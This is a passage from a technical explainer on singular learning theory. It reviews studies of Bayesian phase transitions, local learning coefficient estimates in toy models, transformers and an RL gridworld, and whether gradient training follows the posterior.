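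3. Average the ratio (E′ − U)²/(E − U)² over the particles, counting those above the new ceiling as zero. This measures how much the softened volume has shrunk.
4. Replace the particles above the new ceiling with copies of survivors, then move all of them with a gradient-based Markov chain.
5. Repeat until the remaining volume can contribute almost nothing.

Multiplying the shrinkage factors gives G(E), the prior average of (E − U)² below the ceiling. Integrating (E − U)² exp(−E) over E from U to infinity gives 2exp(−U), so the marginal likelihood is ½∫G(E) exp(−E) dE.

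Yallup tested the method on a "spike and slab" posterior, a narrow peak inside a broad one, with 90 percent of the mass in the narrow peak. A particle in the slab almost never moves into the spike by chance because the spike has so little volume, even though the energy falls all the way to the centre. Energies between those of the two peaks are also rare at every temperature, so a temperature ladder skips them, while a falling ceiling on the energy forces the particles through them.

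Tempered sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of particles through a series of temperatures, underestimated the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 in every dimension tested, from 10 to 500. This error equals log 10 because the sampler missed the spike entirely, and the spike holds 90 percent of the posterior. Quenched Ensemble Sampling matched the exact value to within the variation between runs. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, did not reveal the failure. In ten dimensions, its nominal value per gradient evaluation was seven times higher for the tempered sampler than for Quenched Ensemble Sampling.

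The advantage also held on a physical model with 1,600 variables and two equally probable phases. The new method put 54 percent of its samples in the ordered phase, close to the correct 50 percent. Tempering put none there, even with 10,000 temperatures. The new method needed about 11,500 energy levels, and its run had to continue far past the usual stopping point to reach the second phase.

Separate basins are harder to sample because once the ceiling drops below the pass between them, particles can't cross to correct an imbalance. On a test with two equal modes in ten dimensions, the occupancy of one mode averaged 0.49 but varied by 0.24 between runs. A deviation of that size changes the log-odds by about 1, so estimating occupancy this way takes repeated runs.

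### Did the scan find transitions in neural networks?

Yallup then sampled small Bayesian neural networks on five standard classification datasets with 208 to 1,599 examples. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units and between 528 and 1,280 parameters. Predictions on held-out data were nearly the same for all the samplers, and the No-U-Turn sampler was the most efficient. The new method produced 1.4 to 2.0 times as many effective samples per gradient evaluation as tempering.

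Unlike the No-U-Turn sampler, it also estimates the marginal likelihood. The table gives the log ratio of the marginal likelihoods of tanh to ReLU networks, so a positive number favours tanh.

| Dataset | Quenched | Tempered | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | −6.2 | +2.3 |
| Heart disease | +7.7 | +7.7 | +19.6 |
| Sonar | +5.3 | +5.2 | +15.7 |
| Australian credit | +10.5 | +10.6 | +36.9 |
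| Red wine | −37.3 | −37.9 | +15.9 |

The Laplace approximation gives the opposite winner on two of the five datasets. It is the same Gaussian approximation that fails at degenerate minima, and here it also depends on a single trained solution.

To look for transitions, Yallup continued the runs to much lower energies and plotted the posterior distribution of the energy level. Two coexisting phases with different energies should produce two peaks with a valley between them. The spike-and-slab target clearly showed this pattern, and the valley deepened as the dimension grew. The neural networks showed no evidence of a first-order transition on any of the five datasets.

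This result is only weak evidence against internal model selection. When two phases tie and their constants are equal, their average energies differ by about Δλ(log n − 1). The variance of the energy within a phase is about λ in a regular model, and the method's smoothing adds 3 to it. For λ = 100 and n = 500, the two peaks would merge unless Δλ were above roughly 4. A change as small as that from 5-gon to 6-gon would not be detectable in a network of that complexity. The scan also used only one sample size per dataset, whereas two phases have comparable mass only near their critical sample size. Yallup regards such transitions in finite networks on real data as an open question.

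### What local sampling can measure

The networks people want to study are far too big for these methods. Researchers instead estimate the LLC around one trained parameter w*, using a quadratic penalty to keep the samples near it. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) the penalty is (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*.

The LLC describes the shape of one basin. The tether stops the sampler from reaching other phases, so the samples contain no information about how much mass those phases have or whether they exist. The estimate also subtracts L_n(w*) and leaves out the constant c_α. One can estimate the LLC in each known phase, combine it with the loss and compare the results, but the comparison is still a prediction from the formula.

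The usual sampler for large models is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy gradient descent that Lau and colleagues used. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs that SGLD converges to the whole posterior assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that deep linear networks violate this assumption. For example, in the network f(x) = abx with c = 1, the gradient of the loss at a = b = s is about s³ in each weight when s is large. With step size ε, if s² exceeds about 4/(εnβ), a step overshoots the origin and lands farther from it than it started, and the next step overshoots by even more.

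Near a minimum, SGLD works much better than this suggests. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs, in models of up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight was the most accurate. They say theory does not yet explain this success.

### Fluctuations when two phases coexist

A transition should also show up in how much a quantity varies over the posterior. Suppose phase u has a share π of the mass and phase v has the rest. Let f be any measured quantity, with mean μ_u and variance s_u² in phase u, and μ_v and s_v² in phase v. The overall mean is πμ_u + (1 − π)μ_v, and the average of f² is π(s_u² + μ_u²) + (1 − π)(s_v² + μ_v²). Subtracting the square of the mean gives

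Var(f) = πs_u² + (1 − π)s_v² + π(1 − π)(μ_u − μ_v)².

The last term comes from the difference between the phases, and it is largest at π = ½. If f is the number of corners (5 or 6), this term is the whole variance. According to the free energy formula, it rises from 0.09 at n = 477 to 0.25 at n = 601 and falls back to 0.09 at n = 721.

For other quantities, the peak can move or vanish. The total variance is largest at π = ½ + (s_u² − s_v²)/(2(μ_u − μ_v)²), so unequal spreads shift the peak towards the phase with the larger spread. If the difference between s_u² and s_v² is at least (μ_u − μ_v)², there is no peak. A peak can also appear without a second phase, as in the single-Gaussian counterexample to Plummer's temperature scans. Fluctuations measured from a chain stuck in one phase omit the between-phase term, so measuring them does not solve the mixing problem.

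### Which training examples matter, and when

Lee and colleagues apply the same argument to data attribution, the study of how individual training examples affect a model. They measure the influence of example i on example j by how much j's average loss over the posterior changes when i gets slightly more weight. This equals −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j), where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the two losses. Negative influence means i helps the model learn j.

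With two phases, the covariance gains the term

π(1 − π)(μ_{i,u} − μ_{i,v})(μ_{j,u} − μ_{j,v}),

where μ_{i,u} is the average loss on example i in phase u. Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak at a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the phases disagree most. It can also change sign, either because of this term or because the covariances within the two phases differ.

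They first tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight objects. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" in the early stage but hindered that learning while the network was separating mammals from birds. The influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, although they had chosen the sampler settings that matched retraining best. Removing "dog" for only 100 epochs affected "cat" most at about the times when the measured influence was strongest.

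In language models, they studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In a 14-million-parameter model, the influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the attention heads responsible for induction formed. They then trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same initialization, giving such tokens four times the usual weight during different 500-step windows. The extra weight delayed or disrupted induction when applied in the first 1,500 steps, but sped it up when applied after step 4,000, with the heads forming by about step 5,000 instead of 7,000.

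These experiments are good evidence that the effect of an example depends on when the network sees it, but much weaker evidence that the posterior is split between two phases at those moments. The sampler was tethered to each checkpoint, and in the linear network the tether alone limited its standard deviation to about 0.014 in any direction, so it was unlikely to reach a second phase. The between-phase term also predicts the wrong sign. Learning to separate mammals from birds lowers the loss on both "dog" and "sparrow", so the term predicts that "dog" should help, but the measured peak was harmful. The cause is more likely local. While the network still treats animals alike, moving their shared prediction towards mammals improves "dog" and worsens "sparrow". The authors also reproduce the peaks with a calculation from gradient training that involves no posterior. They call the link between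 Bayesian learning and SGD the main theoretical gap in their framework.

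## From posterior transitions to transitions during gradient training

No theorem connects the posterior's transitions to those of SGD, but there is a conjecture, which Chen and colleagues named the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if training moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point α to that of another, β, without meeting a third in between, then a Bayesian phase transition from α to β also exists at some sample size.

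The Bayesian transition only has to be local, so neither phase has to dominate the posterior. The hypothesis does not imply that every Bayesian transition occurs in training, and many may never do so. It also gives no rule for converting training steps into sample sizes.

Since training lowers the loss, a critical sample size normally exists only if the learning coefficient λ rises. A move from phase α to a phase β with a lower loss, a lower λ and a lower constant would refute the hypothesis, because β would have more posterior mass than α at every n. In practice, the hypothesis is close to the simpler claim that every drop in loss brings a rise in complexity.

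Critical points of the loss shape both the posterior and the path of gradient descent, so we would expect the same polygons in both even if the transitions were unrelated. The shared critical points are therefore not evidence that the transitions are related.

### Training runs in the toy model

Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature TMS network in two sets of runs. In the first, they drew 1,000 examples and started SGD at a 4-gon with Gaussian noise added (standard deviation 0.01). Each run lasted 4,500 epochs on these same examples, or 225,000 steps, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They chose this starting point to produce transitions, because it puts the network near high-loss critical points early in training, but only seven or eight of 30 random seeds had one.

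In the second set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, where simple, high-loss phases still have noticeable mass. They trained each run for 5,000 epochs, again on 1,000 examples. The loss curves plateaued at the loss values of the polygons in their catalogue.

In both sets they estimated the LLC during training. Typically, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC stepped up each time. This partly results from the design, because a run that starts at a simple, inaccurate solution has little room to become simpler. Neither set used an ordinary random initialisation.

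The table lists the eight transitions they found. A plus sign marks an ignored feature with a positive bias, as before, and a minus sign marks a vertex with a large negative bias that switches off its output. The LLCs are estimated separately at each critical point, except in the last row, where they are exact. The critical sample sizes come from the free energy formula, using the prior term as Δc.

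| Transition | Loss | LLC | Approximate n_cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 20 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 90 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 10 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 80 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 220 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 | 380 |
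| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.0 → 8.5 | 1,600 |

In each of the first seven transitions, one feature with a positive bias, for which the network had been outputting a constant guess, gets its own arrow. The number of represented features therefore rises by one, and the number of plus signs falls by one. Features whose output is off stay off. Three of the four observed sequences end when no plus signs are left, at 4⁻, 4⁻⁻ and 4.

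The likely reason is that ReLU passes no gradient through an output that is always zero. An output that guesses a constant positive value is still active, so SGD can adjust its weight vector. When an output is zero for every input, the training data produce no gradient for its bias.

### Negative complexity estimates

LLC estimates made during training were negative at very degenerate points, although a true learning coefficient cannot be negative. The estimator multiplies the excess loss of its samples by n/log n, and this excess is negative if the sampler moves to a phase with lower loss. At n = 1,000 the multiplier is 145, so a drop of one step on the staircase, about 0.049, gives an estimate of −7.

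For the values in the table, Chen and colleagues used much smaller sampling steps and discarded any chain that spent more than 5 percent of its samples below the starting loss. The resulting estimates are sensible and in the expected order. But this method keeps only the chains that had not yet followed a path to lower loss, and if such a path exists, it isn't clear that the estimates are learning coefficients at all.

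### Do these transitions have Bayesian antecedents?

Chen and colleagues conclude that six of the eight probably do. In the other two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, the estimated LLC rises by only 0.2 and 0.07, while the estimates have standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0. The predicted crossings are at about 10 or 20 examples, too few for the formula to be reliable.

The order of the transitions is somewhat better evidence. In every sequence with more than one transition, the transitions that came later in training have larger critical sample sizes (20 then 90, 80 then 220, and 190 then 380 then 1,600), although the hypothesis does not require this.

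However, posterior samples have not directly confirmed these crossings. Seven of the eight lie below n = 400, where Chen and colleagues warn against relying on their comparison of samples and theory. The eighth, from 5 to 5⁺, lies where both phases have almost no mass. At n = 1,600 the formula gives the 6-gon about 200 million times the posterior mass of either, so no sampler would detect the swap, and this antecedent is known only from the crossing of two calculated curves.

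The crossing also occurs at a larger sample size than this run used. The training set had 1,000 examples, and at n = 1,000 the formula still gives the 5-gon about 30 times the mass of the 5⁺-gon. Training therefore moved from the more probable phase to the less probable one, because the loss was lower there. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that the crossing exist at some sample size, but it shows that the hypothesis is little help in predicting what SGD will do on a given dataset.

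Sampling clearly supports only one Bayesian transition in this network, the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon. Chen and colleagues never saw this switch in training, and they suggest that it may occur with a low probability per step.

The loss formula shows why a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon should be rare. At the 5-gon, the sixth feature's arrow and bias lie in a flat region where their gradient is zero on every training example, so neither the average slope nor minibatch noise moves them. Near the edge of that region the bias can become positive, and the loss then falls as the bias rises to 1/12, at the 5⁺-gon. To reach the 6-gon, the sixth arrow would then have to grow from zero. With the other weights fixed, this raises the loss at first, by about 0.09 times the square of the arrow's length.

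### Training time and sample size

The most basic objection is that the sample size n never changes during these runs. The posterior for 1,000 fixed examples is one fixed distribution, and repeating the examples 4,500 times does not alter it. Murfet, a co-author of the TMS paper, said on Filan's podcast, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that expecting the posterior's changes to reappear during training is "not a theoretically justified step at this point", and regards it as a prediction to test empirically. When training uses each example only once, the number of examples seen grows with the number of steps. This brings training closer to the Bayesian setting, but SGD still keeps one parameter instead of a distribution.

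The two kinds of transition could also come in the same order without one standing behind the other. In a two-layer linear network, training can learn separate components, or modes, of the relation between inputs and outputs. As *Math for AI safety* sets out, if the two layers start in balance and suitably aligned, the learned strength a of a mode with true strength s follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

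where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, a mode with s = 0.2 reaches half its strength after about 13τ and one with s = 0.1 after about 23τ. On the Bayesian side, with standardised inputs and unit noise, learning a mode lowers the loss by s²/2. If it raises λ by 2 and the constants are equal, the critical sample sizes are about 650 and 3,200. Both processes learn the stronger mode first, but halving s multiplies the training time by 1.7 and the sample size by 5. The match in order holds because strong modes are easier to learn by either route, and there is no fixed exchange rate between steps and samples.

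### Treating SGD as a tempered posterior

A more ambitious reply is that SGD itself samples from a kind of posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: small steps, random batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that changes slowly across parameter space. Suppose also that the noise is equally strong in all directions, with variance s² per example in each coordinate. For batch size B and learning rate η, SGD then settles into a density proportional to

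exp(−2B L_n(w)/(ηs²)).

This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and an effective sample size nβ of 2B/(ηs²). The actual number of examples cancels out. Lowering the learning rate or raising the batch size would therefore act like adding data. (*A Basin-Selection Perspective* states a temperature proportional to η/(nB), but its loss is an average over examples, for which the calculation gives η/B.)

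The TMS runs fit this picture poorly. With B = 20 and η = 0.005, the effective sample size is 8,000/s². At the 5-gon, s² averages at most 0.05 over the biases, so the effective sample size is above 150,000. If SGD had reached equilibrium, practically every run would have ended at a 6-gon or better, but Chen and colleagues report no move from a 5-gon to a 6-gon. The assumption of equal noise also fails. In the flat region around the 5-gon, the noise for the ignored feature is exactly zero, so SGD does not spread over the volume that gives the 5-gon its low λ.

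In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) drop the assumption that minima are regular. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions can trap the parameters and slow them down. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady state that is a tempered posterior. Its temperature depends on λ, on how fast SGD spreads, and on the length scale ξ at which one measures the movement.

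To test this, they trained many identical networks on a small two-class dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with its share among SGLD samples. One cluster had a larger share among the SGD solutions than among the SGLD samples. After the correction for temperature, the two sets of shares nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This is encouraging, but they chose ξ by how well the theory fitted the observed distribution of SGD solutions, and a free parameter makes it easier to match a handful of clusters. The derivation also needs λ to be constant in the region, which they say tends to hold away from phase transitions, so it describes SGD between transitions rather than during the transitions that the hypothesis is about.

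Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies where noise moves the parameters once the training loss is zero. In the earlier example, the loss a²b⁴/2, λ is 1/2 on the axis a = 0 and 1/4 on the axis b = 0. If the parameters start on the first axis, at a distance b from the crossing, noise repeatedly moves a away from zero and the gradient moves it back. The valley is wider where b is smaller, so on average the gradient also moves b towards the crossing. Larsson's calculation suggests that, in the limit of weak noise, the parameters reach the crossing, move onto the more degenerate axis, b = 0, and stay there.

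More generally, the candidate limit moves through regions of lower and lower λ. Noisy training thus seems to favour degenerate solutions among equally good ones, as the posterior does. But every point on the path has the same loss, so the result does not explain the other half of the tradeoff, in which λ rises as the loss falls. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limit. The argument also requires noise of equal strength in all directions and an analytic loss, and the latter condition excludes most ReLU networks, including TMS. Finally, the argument uses the loss on one fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the population loss.

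### Barriers and starting points

The course of a training run often depends on its starting point, but the posterior does not depend on where training starts. Suppose f(x) = abx and the true slope is 1. A run from a = b = 0.01 has a long plateau, but a run from a = 2, b = 0.1 does not. From a = 0.01, b = −0.01, noiseless gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle at the origin.

Chen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if its two phases are far apart or a high barrier separates them, and that the hypothesis covers only transitions that training does make. Murfet made a similar distinction in the interview. If two solutions are close together and training could move to either one next, it is reasonable to test whether training moves to the one the posterior prefers. If they are far apart in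 parameter space, the outcome depends on the whole path, and Murfet thought a Bayesian account might be very hard to give.

Filan raised a harder version of the problem, in which deep linear networks learn in stages when their initial weights are tiny but not when they are large. If the distribution of initial weights plays the role of the prior, it enters the free energy only through the constant term. Murfet had not studied the question but guessed that the constant might be enough to explain the difference, since in TMS it matters at the sample sizes used in the experiments. The constant might explain why some phases are favoured at moderate n, but it can only move, create or remove a critical sample size. It does not determine whether a downhill path leads from one phase to the other, which seems to be what matters for the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

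### Plateaus at saddles

The third objection is that gradient descent often lingers near saddles, which cannot represent phases. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, for example, defines the LLC only at a local minimum.

This affects most of the TMS transitions. Six of the eight start from a 4-gon with at least one plus sign and one minus sign, and no such 4-gon is a local minimum of the population loss. The arrow of a switched-off vertex can change length without changing the loss, so that the arrows no longer sum to zero. If the arrow of a guessed feature then grows in the direction opposite to their sum, the loss falls. The formula's critical sample sizes for these six transitions are therefore calculated as if the starting point were a local minimum, when it is on a slope or a saddle.

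The posterior can still be concentrated near a saddle when data are scarce. In the network f(x) = abx with a true slope of 0.1, the excess loss at the origin is only 0.005. At n = 100, ignoring sampling noise and the prior, the posterior density at the origin is lower than on the curve of exact solutions by a factor of only e^0.5, or 1.6. As n grows further, the posterior mass moves away from the origin. An escape from a saddle therefore does have something like a Bayesian antecedent, but it is a gradual separation within one region, which a comparison of nL + λ log n between two separate basins does not describe.

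The staircase picture might still hold under a different measure of complexity. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem for deep linear networks, where each plateau is at a saddle. As one candidate, it suggests measuring the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, and taking the exponent at which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. The hope is that this exponent increases as the loss decreases.

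In the smallest example, f(x) = abx with a true slope of 1, the exponent falls rather than rises as training leaves the saddle at the origin. Near the origin, the loss differs from its value there by about −ab. The region where |ab| < ε has an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = 1, the exponent is the ordinary λ = 1/2.

Larger networks have the same problem. Near any saddle of an analytic loss, the parameters with the same loss as the saddle form a surface that separates higher losses from lower ones, and the volume being measured is that of a thin layer around this surface. At most points on the surface, the layer's thickness is proportional to ε, or to a smaller power of ε where the loss is flatter. The volume's exponent is therefore at most 1 at any saddle, however many modes the network has learned, so it cannot increase from one saddle to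 the next as the LLC estimates do.

*Math for AI safety* also proposes running Lau and colleagues' estimator along a simulated staircase, since it returns a number at any parameter. The TMS runs suggest that unless the sampling steps are very small, the chains will slide off the saddle and the estimates will turn negative.

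## Tests in transformers and a reinforcement-learning agent

In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues could compare training with a catalogue of critical points. Nobody has such a catalogue for a transformer, so tests in larger networks rely on a weaker prediction. As training lowers the loss in stages, the estimated LLC should rise, and its rises should coincide with recognisable changes in what the network does. Three studies, all co-authored by Murfet, have tested this, two in small transformers and one in an agent that learns from rewards.

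### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

The other network, with about 50,000 parameters, learns to do linear regression "in context". Each input sequence has its own vector t, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and consists of pairs (x, y) in which y is t·x plus noise. Because t is not part of the input, the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

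They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints with Lau and colleagues' method, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The posterior motivates this choice, since a plateau in the LLC might mean the network is briefly near one solution. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage. The table labels the stages LM for the language model and LR for linear regression.

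| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come to match bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The network predicts roughly zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the context |
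| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |

Bigram statistics record how often one token follows another. At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best that these statistics allow. Removing information about token positions barely changed the loss during LM1, but began to raise it in LM2.

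The induction circuit needs two kinds of head. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. An induction head in the second layer uses this to find where the current token occurred earlier and what followed it. The second-layer heads had begun to use the first-layer heads' output in LM2, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. Both networks also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

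The stages were fairly reproducible. With five random seeds per network, stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language run, and all five regression stages appeared in every regression run. Two standard measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression network.

The match between the stages and behaviour is harder to judge. The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for a zero slope. Hoogland and colleagues chose task-specific metrics to check the stages, but they do not report how often randomly placed boundaries would have fallen near some change in those metrics. They also leave for future work the question of whether changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure.

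### Stages in which the LLC fell

The estimated LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. In LR3 and LR4, the two regression stages, the network was still improving on typical sequences, so it was moving to solutions that were more accurate and, by this measure, simpler. Such a move has no critical sample size unless the constant terms create one.

Hoogland and colleagues have a partial explanation for the regression network. When most of the weights in its final normalisation layer go to zero, the output depends on only a few internal dimensions, and many other parameters stop affecting it. They have no comparable explanation for LM3, though they suggest that interactions between attention heads may be involved. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

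The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of small excess loss, but the estimates for the language model were made far from that limit. For a million training sequences, the usual multiplier in the estimator, nβ = n/log n, would be about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues used 100/log 100, or about 22, because large values of nβ require very small sampling steps and long chains. At that setting, an estimate of 20 means that the sampled networks' loss is about 0.9 nats per token higher than the checkpoint's. The estimates may still be a sensible, coarser measure of complexity, but there is no theorem that they rank solutions in the same order as the learning coefficient.

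### Ridge regression as a passing stage

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the regression task to study a competition between two known solutions. They drew the hidden vectors, or tasks, from a fixed list of M vectors sampled from a standard normal distribution, where M is the task diversity. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters at values of M from 1 to 2¹⁵, plus one network that got a new task for every sequence (M = ∞). The inputs had 8 dimensions, each sequence had 16 pairs, and the noise variance σ² was 0.125. All networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 fresh sequences.

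A network that has memorised the list can check each task against the pairs it has seen so far. The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, does this optimally. It gives task t_m a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ_j (y_j − t_m·x_j)²/(2σ²))

and predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. Ridge regression does not use the list. It estimates the task as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and Y contains their outputs. Both estimates are posterior means. For dMMSE the prior is uniform over the M tasks, and for ridge regression it is the normal distribution that the tasks came from. The dMMSE predictor therefore has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, while ridge regression is better on new tasks.

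In one dimension, suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.2. The dMMSE estimate of the slope is 0.92, because 1 fits the pair much better than −1. The ridge estimate is 0.18.

By the end of training, the networks with M up to 128 behaved like dMMSE and those with M of 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The networks with M = 182 and 256 ended up between the two predictors. For M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. The rise began later for larger M, at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128.

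Carroll and colleagues also tracked the networks' outputs on 512 fixed sequences and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The paths of networks with intermediate M bend towards ridge regression before turning to dMMSE. The two directions capture only 27.5 percent of the variation, and random walks also produce curved paths in such plots, so Carroll and colleagues treat the bend as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks shows the same reversal.

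### The loss–complexity account

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by internal model selection. They expected memorising more tasks to take a more complex solution, so the LLC of dMMSE should increase with M. Its advantage in loss should shrink at the same time, since a long list of tasks resembles the normal distribution it came from. This gives three cases:

- With few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it.
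- With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so training should approach ridge regression first.
- With many tasks, dMMSE is much more complex and only slightly more accurate, so training should stay at ridge regression for a very long time.

They tested this by estimating the LLC at the end of training. For small M, the estimate increased with M and passed the value for the M = ∞ network at about the task diversity where the detour begins. This is the best evidence in the study, because the expected crossing could easily have been absent or occurred at a different task diversity.

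Above M = 32, however, the estimated LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising, even though these networks took longer to leave ridge regression as M increased. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely. The sampling chains for the final networks with low M had also not fully converged. There is no dMMSE estimate for large M because no network reached dMMSE.

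The comparison also takes its value for ridge regression from the fully trained M = ∞ network, whereas the theory concerns the ridge-like solution that a network with, say, M = 64 passes through. Estimating the LLC during training might have closed this gap, but the results were mixed. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC jumped at about the time the network began to specialise, but for larger intermediate values the jump was weak or missing. The LLC declined late in training in all the networks, much as in LR3 and LR4, and this decline may have hidden the effect.

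### Training steps are not samples

If training followed the posterior exactly, every network trained on a finite number of tasks M would eventually leave ridge regression, because dMMSE always has a lower loss. But networks with M of 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. The network may be too small to memorise that many tasks, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. Training may have been too short, although near the threshold the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at around step 30,000 of 150,000. The late collapse of weights may have made further change difficult. Gradient training may also differ from Bayesian learning here.

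Even the networks that did specialise did so far later than the theory predicts, if each training sequence counts as one sample. For M = 128, four pairs are usually enough to identify the task. After k pairs, ridge regression still has a squared error of at least about 8 − k, because k inputs determine only k of the 8 dimensions. The loss gap between the two predictors, averaged over the 16 positions, is therefore more than 0.5. If their learning coefficients differed by 1,000, the critical sample size would be about 20,000 sequences, or 20 training steps.

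The network actually began to move away from ridge regression after about 15 million sequences. The learning coefficients would have to differ by about 450,000 for the critical sample size to be that large, and the largest possible coefficient for a network of this size is only 1.3 million. The account may still give the right order of events, but the time a network spends near ridge regression must depend mostly on something else, such as how slowly gradient descent finds a way to memorise the tasks.

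### From loss to regret

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions and receives rewards. The network's parameters w determine a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory τ, and its return r(τ) is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The regret G(w) replaces the population loss, and is the difference between the best achievable average return and the average return of the policy given by w.

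Supervised learning has a likelihood, but a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues assign each trajectory a cost

g(τ) = V*(s_0) − r(τ),

where V*(s_0) is the best expected return from the starting state, and they treat exp(−cost) as a likelihood. A second difficulty is that the data depend on the agent, since an earlier policy w_i may have generated trajectory τ_i. They correct for this by reweighting:

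G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i)/q_{w_i}(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under policy w. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so computing it requires only the two policies' action probabilities. The average of G_n(w) over datasets is G(w), and the posterior is proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w), as before.

For a small neighbourhood U of a local minimum w_0 of the regret, they prove that

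F_n(U) = nG_n(w_0) + λ log n + o_P(log n),

where λ is the learning coefficient of the regret near w_0 and the remainder becomes negligible beside log n. This has the same leading terms as the formula for supervised learning, so it gives the same equation for the critical sample size.

The proof assumes that no possible trajectory returns more than the best expected return. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some parameter gives an optimal policy, but it fails for a slot machine, where a lucky play can return more. (Lau found an error in the original version of this assumption, and the November 2026 revision acknowledges the correction.) A local minimum that is not global must also satisfy an analogue of the relatively finite variance condition, which can again fail for simple, inaccurate phases. The formula holds without this condition if G_n is replaced with the population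 regret G.

The theorem does not strictly cover the network in the experiment. It requires policies that are analytic in w, but the network has ReLU units, which are not analytic. The network's softmax also gives every action a positive probability at any finite weights, so no parameter is exactly optimal.

A more basic difference is that the likelihood fixes the scale of the loss in supervised learning, whereas rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policies unchanged but makes the posterior concentrate as if there were roughly ten times as much data. A critical number of trajectories n therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

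### A mouse in a grid

In the experiment, a mouse must find a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching it in T steps gives a return of γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them.

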